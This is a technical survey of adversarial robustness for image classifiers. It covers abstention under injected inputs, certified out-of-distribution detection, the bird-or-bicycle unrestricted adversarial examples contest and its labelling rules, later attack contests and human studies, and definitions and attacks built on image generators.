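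Some methods avoid this difficulty. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient method for halfspaces, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, if the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) instead makes assumptions about the training distribution. However, halfspaces are far simpler than image networks.

### Inputs that arrive one at a time

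Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, removed the need for a batch. Inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary may insert any number of its own among the ordinary ones. After each answer, the learner sees the true label but not whether the adversary supplied the input. Every wrong label counts against the learner, but abstaining counts against it only when the input is ordinary.

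The results depend heavily on whether the learner is given the distribution of ordinary inputs. If it is, the method in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) is guaranteed to make at most 480 mistakes in a million inputs when $d$ is 10, and on average at most two false rejections.

Edelman and Goel (2026) prove in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that if the learner doesn't know the distribution, the total number of mistakes and false rejections must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of inputs, even for some families with $d = 1$. Their adversary divides the sequence into about $\sqrt{T}$ blocks, each with its own distribution. Only one block is genuine, and the learner can't tell which. Abstaining therefore has about a 1 in $\sqrt{T}$ chance of being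 a false rejection, and answering has a similar chance of being a mistake. Over $T$ inputs, either policy leads to about $\sqrt{T}$ false rejections or mistakes.

Blanchard and colleagues found the best possible trade-off between mistakes and false rejections when the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. Ignoring constant factors, a learner that sees $T$ inputs can make at most $T^{\alpha}$ mistakes and $d\,T^{1-\alpha}$ false rejections, for any α from 0 up to 1. With a million inputs and $d = 1$, it could make about 1,000 of each, or about 100 mistakes and 10,000 false rejections.

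Knowing what ordinary inputs look like is therefore very valuable in this setting, even though the learner aims to get labels right, not to judge realism. For photographs, that knowledge would have to come from something like a generative model, and such models have assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to their own training images.

### Certified low confidence around noise images

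Certificates avoid both the batch and the need for a true label, because they limit a network's confidence instead of its error rate. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a network with two simple density models, one for the training images and one for a broad collection of background images. Each model is a sum of 100 bell-shaped bumps. With $M$ classes and equal weight on the two models, the combined output is

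$$p(y|x) = \frac{p_{\text{net}}(y|x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{1}{M}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

If an image is 100 times as likely under the background model as under the model of the training data, the classifier's confidence with ten classes is at most 10.9%, even if the network alone would give 100%. The background model's bumps are wider, so it dominates far from the training data. There the output approaches an even split among the classes, whereas an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%.

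Because the bumps change predictably with distance, Meinke and Hein can calculate a ball around each noise image in which confidence can't exceed 1.1 times an even split across the classes, or 11% for ten classes. Their distance measure reflects how the training images vary. Their classifier's test error was 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.6% and 23.3% for a plain network.

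A network trained by outlier exposure had rejected ordinary noise well, but when attacked inside the same balls, it failed for all 200 noise images on every dataset. A network trained with a search for fooling images failed for at most 3.5% of them, but it has no proven guarantee.

This method gives no useful certificate for images that resemble the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) addresses such images with interval bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each unit in the network. Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its value must lie between −0.1 and 0.9, and a ReLU narrows the range to 0 to 0.9. Repeating this through every layer gives an upper limit on confidence for all allowed changes to an image, including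 changes no attack has found. Training lowers this limit for a large set of background images.

In the table, guaranteed separation is the probability that a random test image gets higher confidence than the proven upper limit on the confidence of a random outlier. A classifier that gave every image the same confidence would score 50%.

| Training set | Allowed change per value | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, certified network | Guaranteed separation from noise | Guaranteed separation from harder outliers |
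|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% | 100% | 3.3% (letters) |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 95.5% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 97.3% (CIFAR-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 42.3% (CIFAR-100) |

Noise was easy to certify on all three datasets. Photographs from other classes were much harder to certify for the CIFAR-10 network, and some letters look just like digits.

This table shows almost no loss of accuracy, but the plain CIFAR-10 network used for comparison is weak, since the calculation works well only for fairly shallow networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained the certified network and got 87.4% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for a standard deeper network. Their alternative keeps the deeper network and adds a small certified one that estimates the probability $q$ that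 an image belongs to the task. With ten classes, confidence can't exceed $0.9q + 0.1$, so if $q$ is at most 20% throughout a neighbourhood, confidence there is at most 28%.

This restored accuracy to 95.0%. Compared with the retrained network, guaranteed separation rose from 43.4% to 53.3% for house numbers but fell from 72.9% to 38.2% for smoothed noise, which is worse than a constant score would achieve. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, can guarantee a useful rejection rate under attack when the threshold accepts 95% of ordinary images.

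Each certificate covers only one image and those close to it. If nearly every image in a large random sample of static had a low certified limit, nearly all static would too. An attacker who made small changes to random static would then almost always fail, but could instead start from a patterned or nearly blank image. These certificates also don't protect slightly altered photographs of the known classes, the case that Tramèr's reduction covers.

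## A contest that counted only images people agreed on

If a certificate covers only one image and its close neighbours, an attacker can start from a different image. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with a broader goal. Defenders had to build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and never makes a confident mistake on any picture of either that an attacker submits. The classifier could abstain when unsure. A group of people would label each picture, and only pictures they all agreed on would count.

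Because people judged the images, the organisers could drop the distance limit ε. Brown and colleagues point out that ε confines an attacker to a tiny share of all possible images. The size of that share is a poor measure of what a contest gains by dropping ε, because most of the other images are static, which the contest's rules also excluded.

### The labellers' instructions

The organisers took their photographs from Open Images, a large public collection. Labellers decided whether each one was "an unambiguous picture of a bird", an unambiguous picture of a bicycle, or "ambiguous / not obvious". The organisers kept only the images that every labeller called a bird or every labeller called a bicycle. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the resulting dataset has 30,000 images, each 224 pixels square.

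The detailed instructions are stricter than the question suggests. Labellers first say whether the image contains a bird, then whether it contains a bicycle. They choose between "definitely yes", "definitely no" and two unsure answers, and "definitely" means that they are confident no other labeller will guess the opposite. An image, whether from the collection or from an attacker, counts as unambiguous only if it meets all of these conditions:

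- Every labeller answers "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other.
- The largest bird or bicycle takes up at least half of the image.
- It lies entirely within the frame, with nothing in front of it.
- It is a real bird or bicycle and not a painting, drawing, sculpture or toy, although a photorealistic rendering is acceptable.

The two opening questions cover depictions as well as real objects, so a drawing can disqualify an image but can never qualify one. A photograph of a bicycle with a bird painted on its frame is out, and so is a painting of a bicycle. (The instructions don't say whether the gaps between a bicycle's spokes count towards the half.)

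The contest therefore required a certain kind of realism as well as agreement, and it excluded many ordinary photographs that anyone could label, such as one of a sparrow half hidden by a branch. The organisers' announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), had promised more freedom. It invited attackers to submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", including new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and the output of a generative model. In the scheme of Gilmer and colleagues, such an attacker would be content-constrained, which means they must show a particular thing but may show it in any style. The instructions to labellers, however, remove much of the choice of style.

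Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people find easy on any image and that machine learning already solves on ordinary test pictures. Because they were interested in the security of learned systems, they also wanted a task that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. They expected that if they picked an easier task and required entrants to use machine learning, the best entries would barely count as machine learning. Brown and Olsson explain that they discarded ambiguous and non-obvious images to make the challenge as easy as possible for defenders.

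### What it took to break a defence

Suppose that $m$ judges, at least three, look at a submitted image $x$, and that judge $i$ gives the label $j_i(x)$. The classifier $h$ returns "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attack succeeds if

$$j_1(x) = \dots = j_m(x) = A \quad \text{and} \quad h(x) = B,$$

where $A$ is one of the two classes and $B$ is the other. All the judges have to agree that the image unambiguously shows one class, and the model has to label it confidently as the other. In the main contest, a confident answer simply meant any answer except "abstain", and defenders could decide when to abstain by any method they liked. A single success broke the defence, so a low error rate like the one Rejectron guarantees would not be enough.

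To rule out classifiers that always abstain, Brown and colleagues also required each defence to pass a test on a private set of clean images. They state the requirement differently in three places. It is 80% accuracy in the main text, abstention on at most 20% of the set in the overview, and perfect accuracy on 80% of the set in the entry conditions. The difference matters because a classifier that labels 80 of 100 clean images correctly and the other 20 wrongly has 80% accuracy but makes 20 confident mistakes. The version in the entry conditions fits the purpose of the contest best.

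Attackers would get the trained model, the code that runs it and the code that trained it. Brown and colleagues required this because they wanted models that make no confident mistakes, not just models whose mistakes are hard to find. New defences also had to withstand every attack submitted earlier and process at least one image a minute on a single graphics processor. That minimum speed is low enough to allow methods that need a lot of computation, such as analysis by synthesis.

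The first defence to survive 90 days with a prize on offer for breaking it would win half of the prize pool, and the rest would go to attackers. The organisers planned to publish each week's attacks and have labellers check them. Defenders could appeal against an image they considered ambiguous. A review board would re-examine every submitted image, including those the labellers had rejected, before the main prize was paid. Brown and colleagues chose an open-ended contest over a single round because they thought repeated attack and defence would be closer to what a deployed system faces.

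They also had evidence that fixed attacks would not be enough. For a warm-up, they chose three. The first searches for small pixel changes by estimating gradients numerically, the second moves along the boundary between the two classes, and the third tries many rotations and shifts. They then wrote a deliberately useless defence that adds a little random noise to the image and rounds the output to 0 or 1. The rounding hides the gradient from the first attack, and the noise keeps moving the boundary that the second attack follows. This stops the first two attacks without making the classifier any more robust.

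### Five images under the rules

The table applies the rules to five images that a classifier has labelled wrongly or without good reason.

| Image | What the labellers would decide | Does the classifier's answer break the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise labelled "bird" | Not obvious, so invalid | No |
| A clear line sketch of a bicycle labelled "bird" | A drawing, so invalid | No |
| A bird perched on a bicycle, with either label | Both classes present, so invalid | No |
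| A clear photograph of a bird with imperceptible changes, labelled "bicycle" | A bird | Yes |
| The same photograph rotated, labelled "bicycle" | A bird, if all of it is still in the frame | Yes |

The sketch and the bird on a bicycle are invalid even though neither would confuse anyone. Even if three labellers agreed that a picture showed a bird on a bicycle, the organisers would call it ambiguous, because neither label is right by itself. They use "ambiguous" for images that don't fit the list of labels as well as for images that people can't make out.

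The altered photograph would also succeed under the traditional definition. A photograph rotated by 20 degrees could succeed only in the contest, because the rotation changes most of its pixel values by far more than any usual ε. But the bird must fill half of the image, so a large rotation or shift can easily cut off its tail and make the image invalid.

A classifier that labelled all static "bird" would be as eligible for the prize as one that abstained on all of it, because the labellers would reject any static an attacker submitted and the clean test set contains none. Brown and colleagues excluded unrealistic inputs from the problem and did not require anyone to detect them. This was reasonable for their purpose, because static is neither a bird nor a bicycle. But a win in such a contest would not do much to reassure the owner of a phone that unlocks by face recognition. The winning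 classifier might still accept a meaningless pattern, and attackers in the contest would have had no reason to look for one.

A defender might have used a realism detector anyway. Abstaining is penalized only on the clean test set, so the safest policy is to abstain on anything that looks at all unusual. That policy would stop some valid attacks, such as odd composites or birds in strange lighting. The defender therefore has a reason to reject unusual images in general, but no reason to check that the detector works on noise.

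### The price of asking people

Human judgement is slow, and Brown and colleagues limited each team to ten submissions a day. A team using its full allowance for 90 days could submit 900 images, which would require at least 2,700 judgements. Attackers have the model and can test millions of candidates on their own computers before submitting any, which makes the limit less severe, but they still have to guess which composites or newly generated birds people will accept.

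The strictness of the unanimity rule depends heavily on the number of judges, because one doubtful or careless judge is enough to stop an image from counting against a defence. If each judge independently has a 95% chance of calling a certain image a definite bird, three judges will all do so 86% of the time, but nineteen will do so only 38% of the time. A larger panel would therefore shrink the set of images that can count as adversarial examples, even if the images and classifier stayed the same.

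Resubmission, by contrast, helps the attacker. Brown and colleagues expected that an attacker whose image the labellers rejected would usually find it easier to upload a similar one than to appeal. Suppose each judge has a 70% chance of accepting an image. All three judges on a panel then accept it 34% of the time. If the attacker uploads five near-copies and a fresh panel judges each, at least one passes 88% of the time. A persistent attacker could therefore get borderline images accepted, and the defender would have to rely on an appeal.

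Who judges the images also matters, even for birds. *Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) analysed judgements from professional raters in the United States, Canada and India. Contestants had picked the images because they expected machines to mislabel them. Of 2,781 images submitted under the label "bird", 1,305 were clearly birds and 43 clearly were not. The other 1,433, more than half, were ambiguous, meaning that fewer than two-thirds of the raters gave the same answer, "yes" or "no". Requiring unanimous agreement would have excluded even more images.

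The contestants had chosen difficult cases, so these figures overstate how often people disagree about ordinary photographs. But raters' judgments also differed by nationality. For one drawing, 67% of the American raters accepted the label "bird", 60% of the Canadians rejected it, and all the Indian raters were unsure. This supports Brown and colleagues' decision to exclude drawings, since an attacker's success with a drawing could depend on where the judges lived.

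The wording of the question also affected the verdicts. Parrish and colleagues asked one group whether a label applied to an image and another whether a machine had been right to apply or withhold it. The verdict changed between "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" for 35.8% of the 8,326 images in both tests, but only 15 images switched between "yes" and "no". Some of the other changes may have come from the raters rather than the question, since the second group included no Canadians.

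Using birds and bicycles also avoided disputes over where one class ends and the other begins, since almost nothing is halfway between the two. A classifier of dog breeds or skin diseases has to decide cases on which experts disagree, and a contest on such classes would have to discard many of the images that matter most to users. An attack can still produce something between a bird and a bicycle. When *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* applied a boundary attack to a robust classifier, altered bicycle photographs acquired obvious features of birds. The classifier still labelled the examples shown correctly, but labellers might not have agreed unanimously about them.

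Because classifiers can abstain, the winner might not be very useful. It could refuse to classify one in five clear, well-framed photographs and nearly everything else. Brown and colleagues accepted this because they thought systems should detect when they are uncertain. For instance, a home assistant can ask who should receive a message if it is uncertain, but it may send the message to the wrong person if it is wrongly confident.

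Abstaining also helps less against small changes to an image than it might seem to. The classifier has to label most clean photographs, and Tramèr's reduction suggests that rejecting slightly altered copies of those photographs is nearly as hard as labelling the copies correctly.

### A warm-up without a main event

The organisers planned to open the main contest once someone had conclusively beaten the three fixed attacks. The project's GitHub scoreboard, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, shows how close entrants came by listing each classifier's accuracy when it may abstain on 20% of the images.

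| Classifier | Date | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | Numerical gradient attack | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

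Within 15 months, accuracy on the pixel attacks had gone from almost zero to 100%. But the boundary attack used only 100 images, and a classifier that gets all 100 right could still have a true error rate of about 3%, far too high for a contest in which one error is enough to lose. The attacks were also known in advance, a weakness the organisers had exposed with their worthless defence.

In April 2020, the organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry by Qin and colleagues and preparing to launch the full contest. That contest seems never to have opened. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the project's page from October 2024, still carried the April 2020 notice. Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a more recent listing, gives 17 September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code. So nobody has found out whether a defence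 could survive 90 days of open attack under these rules, or whether the labelling system would have worked when contestants had money at stake.

### How later contests judged validity

In 2021, Alibaba and Tsinghua University ran a contest in which attackers altered ImageNet photographs with no fixed limit on the changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, by the organisers Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), describes three stages with 5,000 photographs each. In the first two stages, a program scored each attack by multiplying its success rate by a measure of how natural the altered images looked as a group and a measure of how closely each one resembled its original. Chen and colleagues added the resemblance measure to stop contestants from submitting suitable pictures found online, a practice they considered meaningless. Such pictures would have been valid attacks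 in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

People judged the final stage. Five annotators compared each altered image with its original and voted on whether the meaning had changed, with the majority deciding. They also rated its quality on five levels. The final score was

$$\sum_{\hat{x}\,:\,F(\hat{x}) \neq y} S_s(\hat{x}) \, \frac{S_q(\hat{x})}{5},$$

where the sum covers the altered images $\hat{x}$ that the model $F$ labelled wrongly, $S_s$ is 1 if the meaning was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and $S_q$ is the average quality rating. (Chen and colleagues list level 1 as the best quality, but the formula makes sense only if the best images get a 5.) An image that fooled the model, kept its meaning and had a quality of 4 would earn 0.8 points.

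A majority vote lets through many more borderline images than a unanimous one. If each annotator has a 70% chance of accepting an image, a majority of five will accept it 84% of the time, compared with 34% for three judges who must all agree. The quality score partly offsets this leniency by reducing the reward for images that people can barely recognise.

The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. Its images averaged 2.85 for quality, where 3 meant "so so" and images whose meaning had changed counted as zero. The team used a perturbation-based attack that tried seven limits on the change in each pixel value, from 4 to 64 levels out of 255, and kept the smallest change that also fooled a separate set of models. It published a version of the method as *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022). Contestants could in theory make any change,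 but the judges compared each image with its original and rewarded small changes.

Google researchers took the opposite approach in CATS4ML, a contest that provided the images Parrish and colleagues analysed. Contestants had to search Open Images for unaltered pictures that people can interpret reliably but models get wrong (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021, *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*). An entry scored only if human raters disagreed with the average machine score. Ten people submitted more than 14,000 image-label pairs, of which 10,668 were valid and distinct.

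Raters reached a two-thirds majority on 6,564 of these pairs. At least one of six Google classifiers was wrong on 72.8% of them, and all six were wrong on 710, or 10.8%. These are not ordinary error rates, because the contestants were looking for mistakes, and the classifiers were variants of a 2015 design. Still, people were able to find many unrestricted adversarial examples by browsing photographs, without a generator or access to a model's weights. Human validation also ruled out 38.5% of the distinct pairs as too ambiguous to use.

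A 2025 contest on fooling detectors of generated images used no human judges. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025), thirteen teams competed on success rate and on structural similarity, an automatic measure of how closely an altered image matches the original. The true label is easier to establish in this setting because an altered generated image is still generated, whatever people see in it. The similarity measure therefore only has to check that the picture still looks like the original.

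Automatic measures are appealing because good human studies are expensive. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) designed a standard human study for unrestricted attacks, which they estimated would cost about £215 per attack. They tested six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, with 346 participants in all. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2, "definitely modified", to +2, "definitely real". Fazlija and colleagues would have called an attack imperceptible if the average ratings of real and altered images differed by no more than 0.2.

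None of the six attacks passed. Real photographs averaged 0.92, while those altered by an attack that shifts hue and saturation averaged −1.06, a difference about ten times the permitted gap. Images from two more elaborate colour attacks averaged even lower, at about −1.7. Fazlija and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o in place of people, but it consistently detected the altered images for only four of the six attacks.

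These participants judged whether someone had modified an image, not what it showed. Almost everyone would probably give a −2 to a photograph of a bird recoloured bright purple. But if they all still saw a real bird and the classifier labelled it "bicycle", the image would break a defence in the contest that Brown and colleagues designed.

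## Defining plausible images with an image generator

The organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest, announced in 2018, relied on people to decide which images counted. People can judge only a limited number of images, while an image generator can supply millions of candidates. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) proposed using a generator's output in place of the set of plausible images, then searching that output for images that a classifier gets wrong.

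The search worked well, even against classifiers proven to resist small changes. But when a classifier's label for an image differs from the generator's, either could be wrong, so people still have to check.

### Legitimate images and an oracle

Song and colleagues start with the set $\mathcal{I}$ of all digital images. A classifier $f$ gives one of $K$ labels to every image in it. A smaller set, $\mathcal{O}$, contains the legitimate images, and an oracle $o$ gives a true label to those images only. In practice the oracle is human judgement, and $\mathcal{O}$ contains the images that look realistic to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

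$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Static lies outside $\mathcal{O}$, where the oracle assigns no label, so a classifier that labels static "cat" has not made an error under this definition. A cat detector that outputs "yes" for the close-up of the sun has made an error, because that image is in $\mathcal{O}$.

Song and colleagues define perturbation-based adversarial examples in the same terms. If $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of test images, these are the members of

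$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \text{some } x' \in \mathcal{T} \text{ has } \lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \epsilon \text{ and } f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Every member of $\mathcal{A}_p$ also belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$. The condition $o(x') = o(x)$ requires $x'$ to have the same true label as $x$. Most researchers assume this holds when ε is small.

Neither definition involves an attacker. If a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a dog "cat", that photograph belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ even though nobody chose it to fool the classifier. The set contains all of a classifier's errors on realistic images, and an attacker tries to find one of them.

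### Searching for errors with AC-GAN

An ideal generator $g(z, y)$ would turn every list of random numbers $z$ and every label $y$ into a legitimate picture of $y$, and could produce every legitimate picture. An attacker could then find all the unrestricted adversarial examples by finding every $z$ and $y$ for which $f(g(z,y)) \neq y$. Song and colleagues approximated this generator with AC-GAN, the design with separate outputs for source and class.

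To make a picture of class $s$ that the classifier labels $t$, their program starts from a random list $z^0$, called a code, and follows the gradient to reduce

$$-\log f(t\,|\,g(z,s)) \;+\; \frac{\lambda_1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\, 0) \;-\; \lambda_2 \log c(s\,|\,g(z,s)).$$

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second keeps each of the $m$ numbers in $z$ close to its starting value, because otherwise every search might end at the same picture. The third is lower for pictures that AC-GAN's own class output, $c$, still assigns to class $s$. If the search fails, the program draws a new starting point and tries again.

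The third term is the only part of the search that checks whether the picture still shows what it should. Song and colleagues gave it a weight of zero in all their attacks on MNIST, so they relied on the generator to produce the requested handwritten digit. A second version of the attack also adds a small amount of noise to the generated picture and adjusts the noise along with the code.

### What the workers decided

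Song and colleagues showed each resulting image to five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers chose from all the possible labels or clicked "N/A" if the image did not look legitimate or fitted no class. Taking the majority answer gave the right label for 99.6% of real MNIST digits.

The table compares the results with those of attacks that make small changes to test images. For the two certified networks, the middle column gives the most that any attack could achieve by changing each pixel by up to 0.1.

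| Classifier | Test images that small changes can spoil | Generated images that workers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| First certified network, MNIST | At most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| Second certified network, MNIST | At most 5.8% | 88.8% |
| Adversarially trained network, MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, faces (male or female) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

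The middle column counts how many test images an attacker can alter so that the classifier mislabels them. The last column covers only generated images that the classifier labelled differently from the generator, and gives the share that people assigned to the intended class. A classifier that erred on one generated image in a million could still score 88.8% in that column, because the program keeps searching until it finds an error. The results show that a search can find errors that people confirm, but not how common those errors are. They also don't contradict the certificates, as Song and colleagues point out, because the certificates cover only small changes.

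Workers confirmed a below-average share of the images meant to show the digit "1", only 48.3% against the first certified network and 57.3% against the second. A slightly altered "1" can easily become a "7" or a meaningless stroke.

The success rate also depends on the voting rule. All five workers agreed on a label for only about half of the images, and for about 55% of the faces. If the label had to be unanimous, as the contest requires, the success rate for faces would fall from around 90% to at most about 55%.

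Song and colleagues tested realism separately by pairing each adversarial image with a real digit and asking people to pick out the artificial one. For images generated to fool the first certified network, people chose correctly 76.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose correctly 92.9% of the time for test digits that an ordinary attack had altered enough to fool the network about as often as the generated digits did. The generated digits therefore looked more natural than the heavily altered ones, but people could still usually tell them from real digits. Most of the generated digits were clear but not fully realistic, and the definition requires realism.

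The images were also fairly specific to the classifier they targeted. Song and colleagues showed other networks the worker-confirmed digits that had fooled the adversarially trained network. A network of the same design without adversarial training got 95.1% of them right, and the two certified networks got 77.1% and 84.3%. When the attack also added noise, the other networks got between 63% and 85% right, and all except the first certified network did worse than they had without the noise.

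### Other definitions based on generators

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, kept the definition but enlarged $\mathcal{O}$ to include every image with a recognisable class, realistic or not. If a classifier of photographs labels a clear line sketch of a bicycle "bird", the sketch is an adversarial example under their choice of $\mathcal{O}$ but not under Song and colleagues'.

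Dunn and colleagues' attack changes the generator's weights instead of searching for an input code. After ordinary training, the generator gets an extra reward whenever the target classifier mislabels one of its images. This reward conflicts with the reward for realism. When the researchers used both rewards from the start, the two gradients ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions. Training for realism first reduced the conflict, and so did applying the extra reward at only about one step in ten.

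People then judged labels and realism in separate tests. They assigned 80% of the digits that the second certified network misclassified to the intended class. When they had to find the generated digit among ten images, they missed it about half the time, whereas they would miss a perfect forgery 90% of the time. In side-by-side comparisons, they mistook the generated digit for the real one 24% of the time, similar to Song and colleagues' 21.8%.

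The adaptive attack was harder to train against. Dunn and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the generator to fool a classifier, added 80,000 of the resulting images to the training set, and trained the classifier again. After 30 rounds, a newly adjusted generator could still produce images of which the classifier labeled more than 80% differently from the generator's intended label. The same kind of training quickly stopped the attack of Song and colleagues, whose generator stays fixed. However, people did not check the images in this experiment, so some of the mismatches may have been errors by the generator rather than the classifier.

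Two other definitions leave people out. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that the classifier no longer gives its original label $y$, although

$$p(y|\tilde{x}) > p(y'|\tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other label } y'.$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels, so the original label must still be the most probable label for the changed image. Nobody knows $p$ for photographs. Stutz and colleagues approximated $p$ by training a separate image generator for each class. They then changed each number in an image's code, which is the generator's input, by at most 0.3. On handwritten digits, this produced changes such as removing the tail of an "8", whereas ordinary attacks produced changes that looked like random noise.

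Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, connect a generator $G$ to a classifier $C$ and treat the pair as one network. They call an image $G(z)$ a "realistic adversarial example" if some code $z'$ within ε of $z$ generates an image that the classifier labels differently, $C(G(z)) \neq C(G(z'))$. The definition does not depend on which label is correct. If the classifier labels one picture of an "8" correctly and labels a picture generated from a code within ε as "3", both pictures qualify, including the correctly labelled one.

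| Definition | Eligible images | What settles the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Images that look realistic to people | People |
| Dunn and colleagues | Images that people can recognise | People |
| Stutz and colleagues | Images that can occur in the data | The data distribution, approximated by one generator per class |
| Fijalkow and Gupta | Anything the generator produces | Nothing, since only a change of label matters |

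Fijalkow and Gupta's version is the easiest to compute. A program can draw random codes to estimate how often a classifier gives the intended label, and 10,000 codes give an estimate accurate to about one percentage point. Checking every code near each of those 10,000 would be far slower, since checking around just one code took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes on a medium-sized network.

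### When the generator is wrong

A generator can fail as a substitute for legitimate images by producing bad images, drawing a different class from the one requested, or never producing some real images.

The first two failures matter more than their frequency suggests, because a search for classifier errors also turns them up. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 digits and 100 of them do not show the requested digit. If the classifier gives none of those 100 the requested label and misclassifies 0.5% of the good images, or about 50, then two-thirds of the roughly 150 apparent errors are generator mistakes. If a better classifier misclassifies only 0.1% of the good images, generator mistakes make up 100 of about 110 apparent errors.

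Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to examine 100 generated digits. The people judged four to be rubbish or misidentified them, which is a low rate for random samples. When Dunn and colleagues used a generator without the extra training and kept only the digits that the certified network mislabelled, people assigned just 66% to the intended class. Dunn and colleagues also cite an earlier attack whose success rate was 8.34%, or 0.83% after its developers kept only digits that people could probably read.

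A classifier can also give a generated image its intended label when people do not. Fijalkow and Gupta's classifiers gave the intended label to between 97.8% and 99.6% of generated digits, although people had correctly identified only 96 in 100. The human sample is too small to be conclusive, but the classifiers may have been confidently labeling digits that people could not read.

Training a separate generator for each class makes a generated image less likely to show the wrong class. Stutz and colleagues also tried a single generator for all classes and reduced the permitted change in the code from 0.3 to 0.1, but some images still crossed into another class. Training a classifier on images from the single generator slightly reduced its accuracy on ordinary test images, whereas training on images from the class-specific generators had improved accuracy for letters and digits.

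The images a generator leaves out are harder to notice. One of Fijalkow and Gupta's classifiers was 99.8% accurate on the MNIST test set and 98.9% accurate on images from a generator trained on the same kind of digits. Accuracy fell to 92.8% when they trained the generator on digits that had been rotated, slanted and shifted. Testing with only the first generator would have missed this weakness, though some of the transformed digits may have been hard for people to recognize too. Two generators trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave nearly the same results. This suggests that chance differences had little effect, but both generators could still leave out the same images because their training images were alike.

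Taken literally, a definition limited to a generator's output would also exclude some real photographs. A generator trained on pets would never produce a close-up of the sun, so a cat detector's error on that photograph would not count. It makes more sense to generate candidate images and let people decide which ones are legitimate, as Song and colleagues did in their experiments.

### Better generators

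Song and colleagues chose digits and faces partly because workers would find them less ambiguous than the CIFAR-10 classes. More varied pictures need a better generator than AC-GAN, which often failed to produce recognisable images of the ImageNet classes.

Dunn and colleagues applied their method to BigGAN, a much stronger generator of ImageNet pictures. Within 40 training steps, a classifier gave over 99% of images a label other than the class requested from BigGAN. Getting the classifier to give a chosen wrong label was harder. About 100 steps were typically enough to do this for more than 10% of images, but a standard measure of image quality fell from 70 to 12. People did not check the ImageNet pictures, and with a drop that large, many may no longer show the requested class.

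In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) argue that the method of Song and colleagues inherently damages image quality because it searches for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. They use StyleGAN, which has separate controls for overall style and fine random detail, and adjust these controls until the classifier is wrong, which usually takes only two to ten steps. Changes to the fine detail are barely visible, while changes to the style can alter colours and poses, and even add or remove objects.

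Researchers disagree about whether style changes preserve the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reject an earlier suggestion that coarse changes might affect it, arguing, for example, that changing the style of a face does not change the person's gender. That may be true of their faces, but whether a change preserves the label depends on the classes. Removing an object can't turn a cat into a car, but removing the bed from a picture of a bedroom might well change what kind of room it shows.

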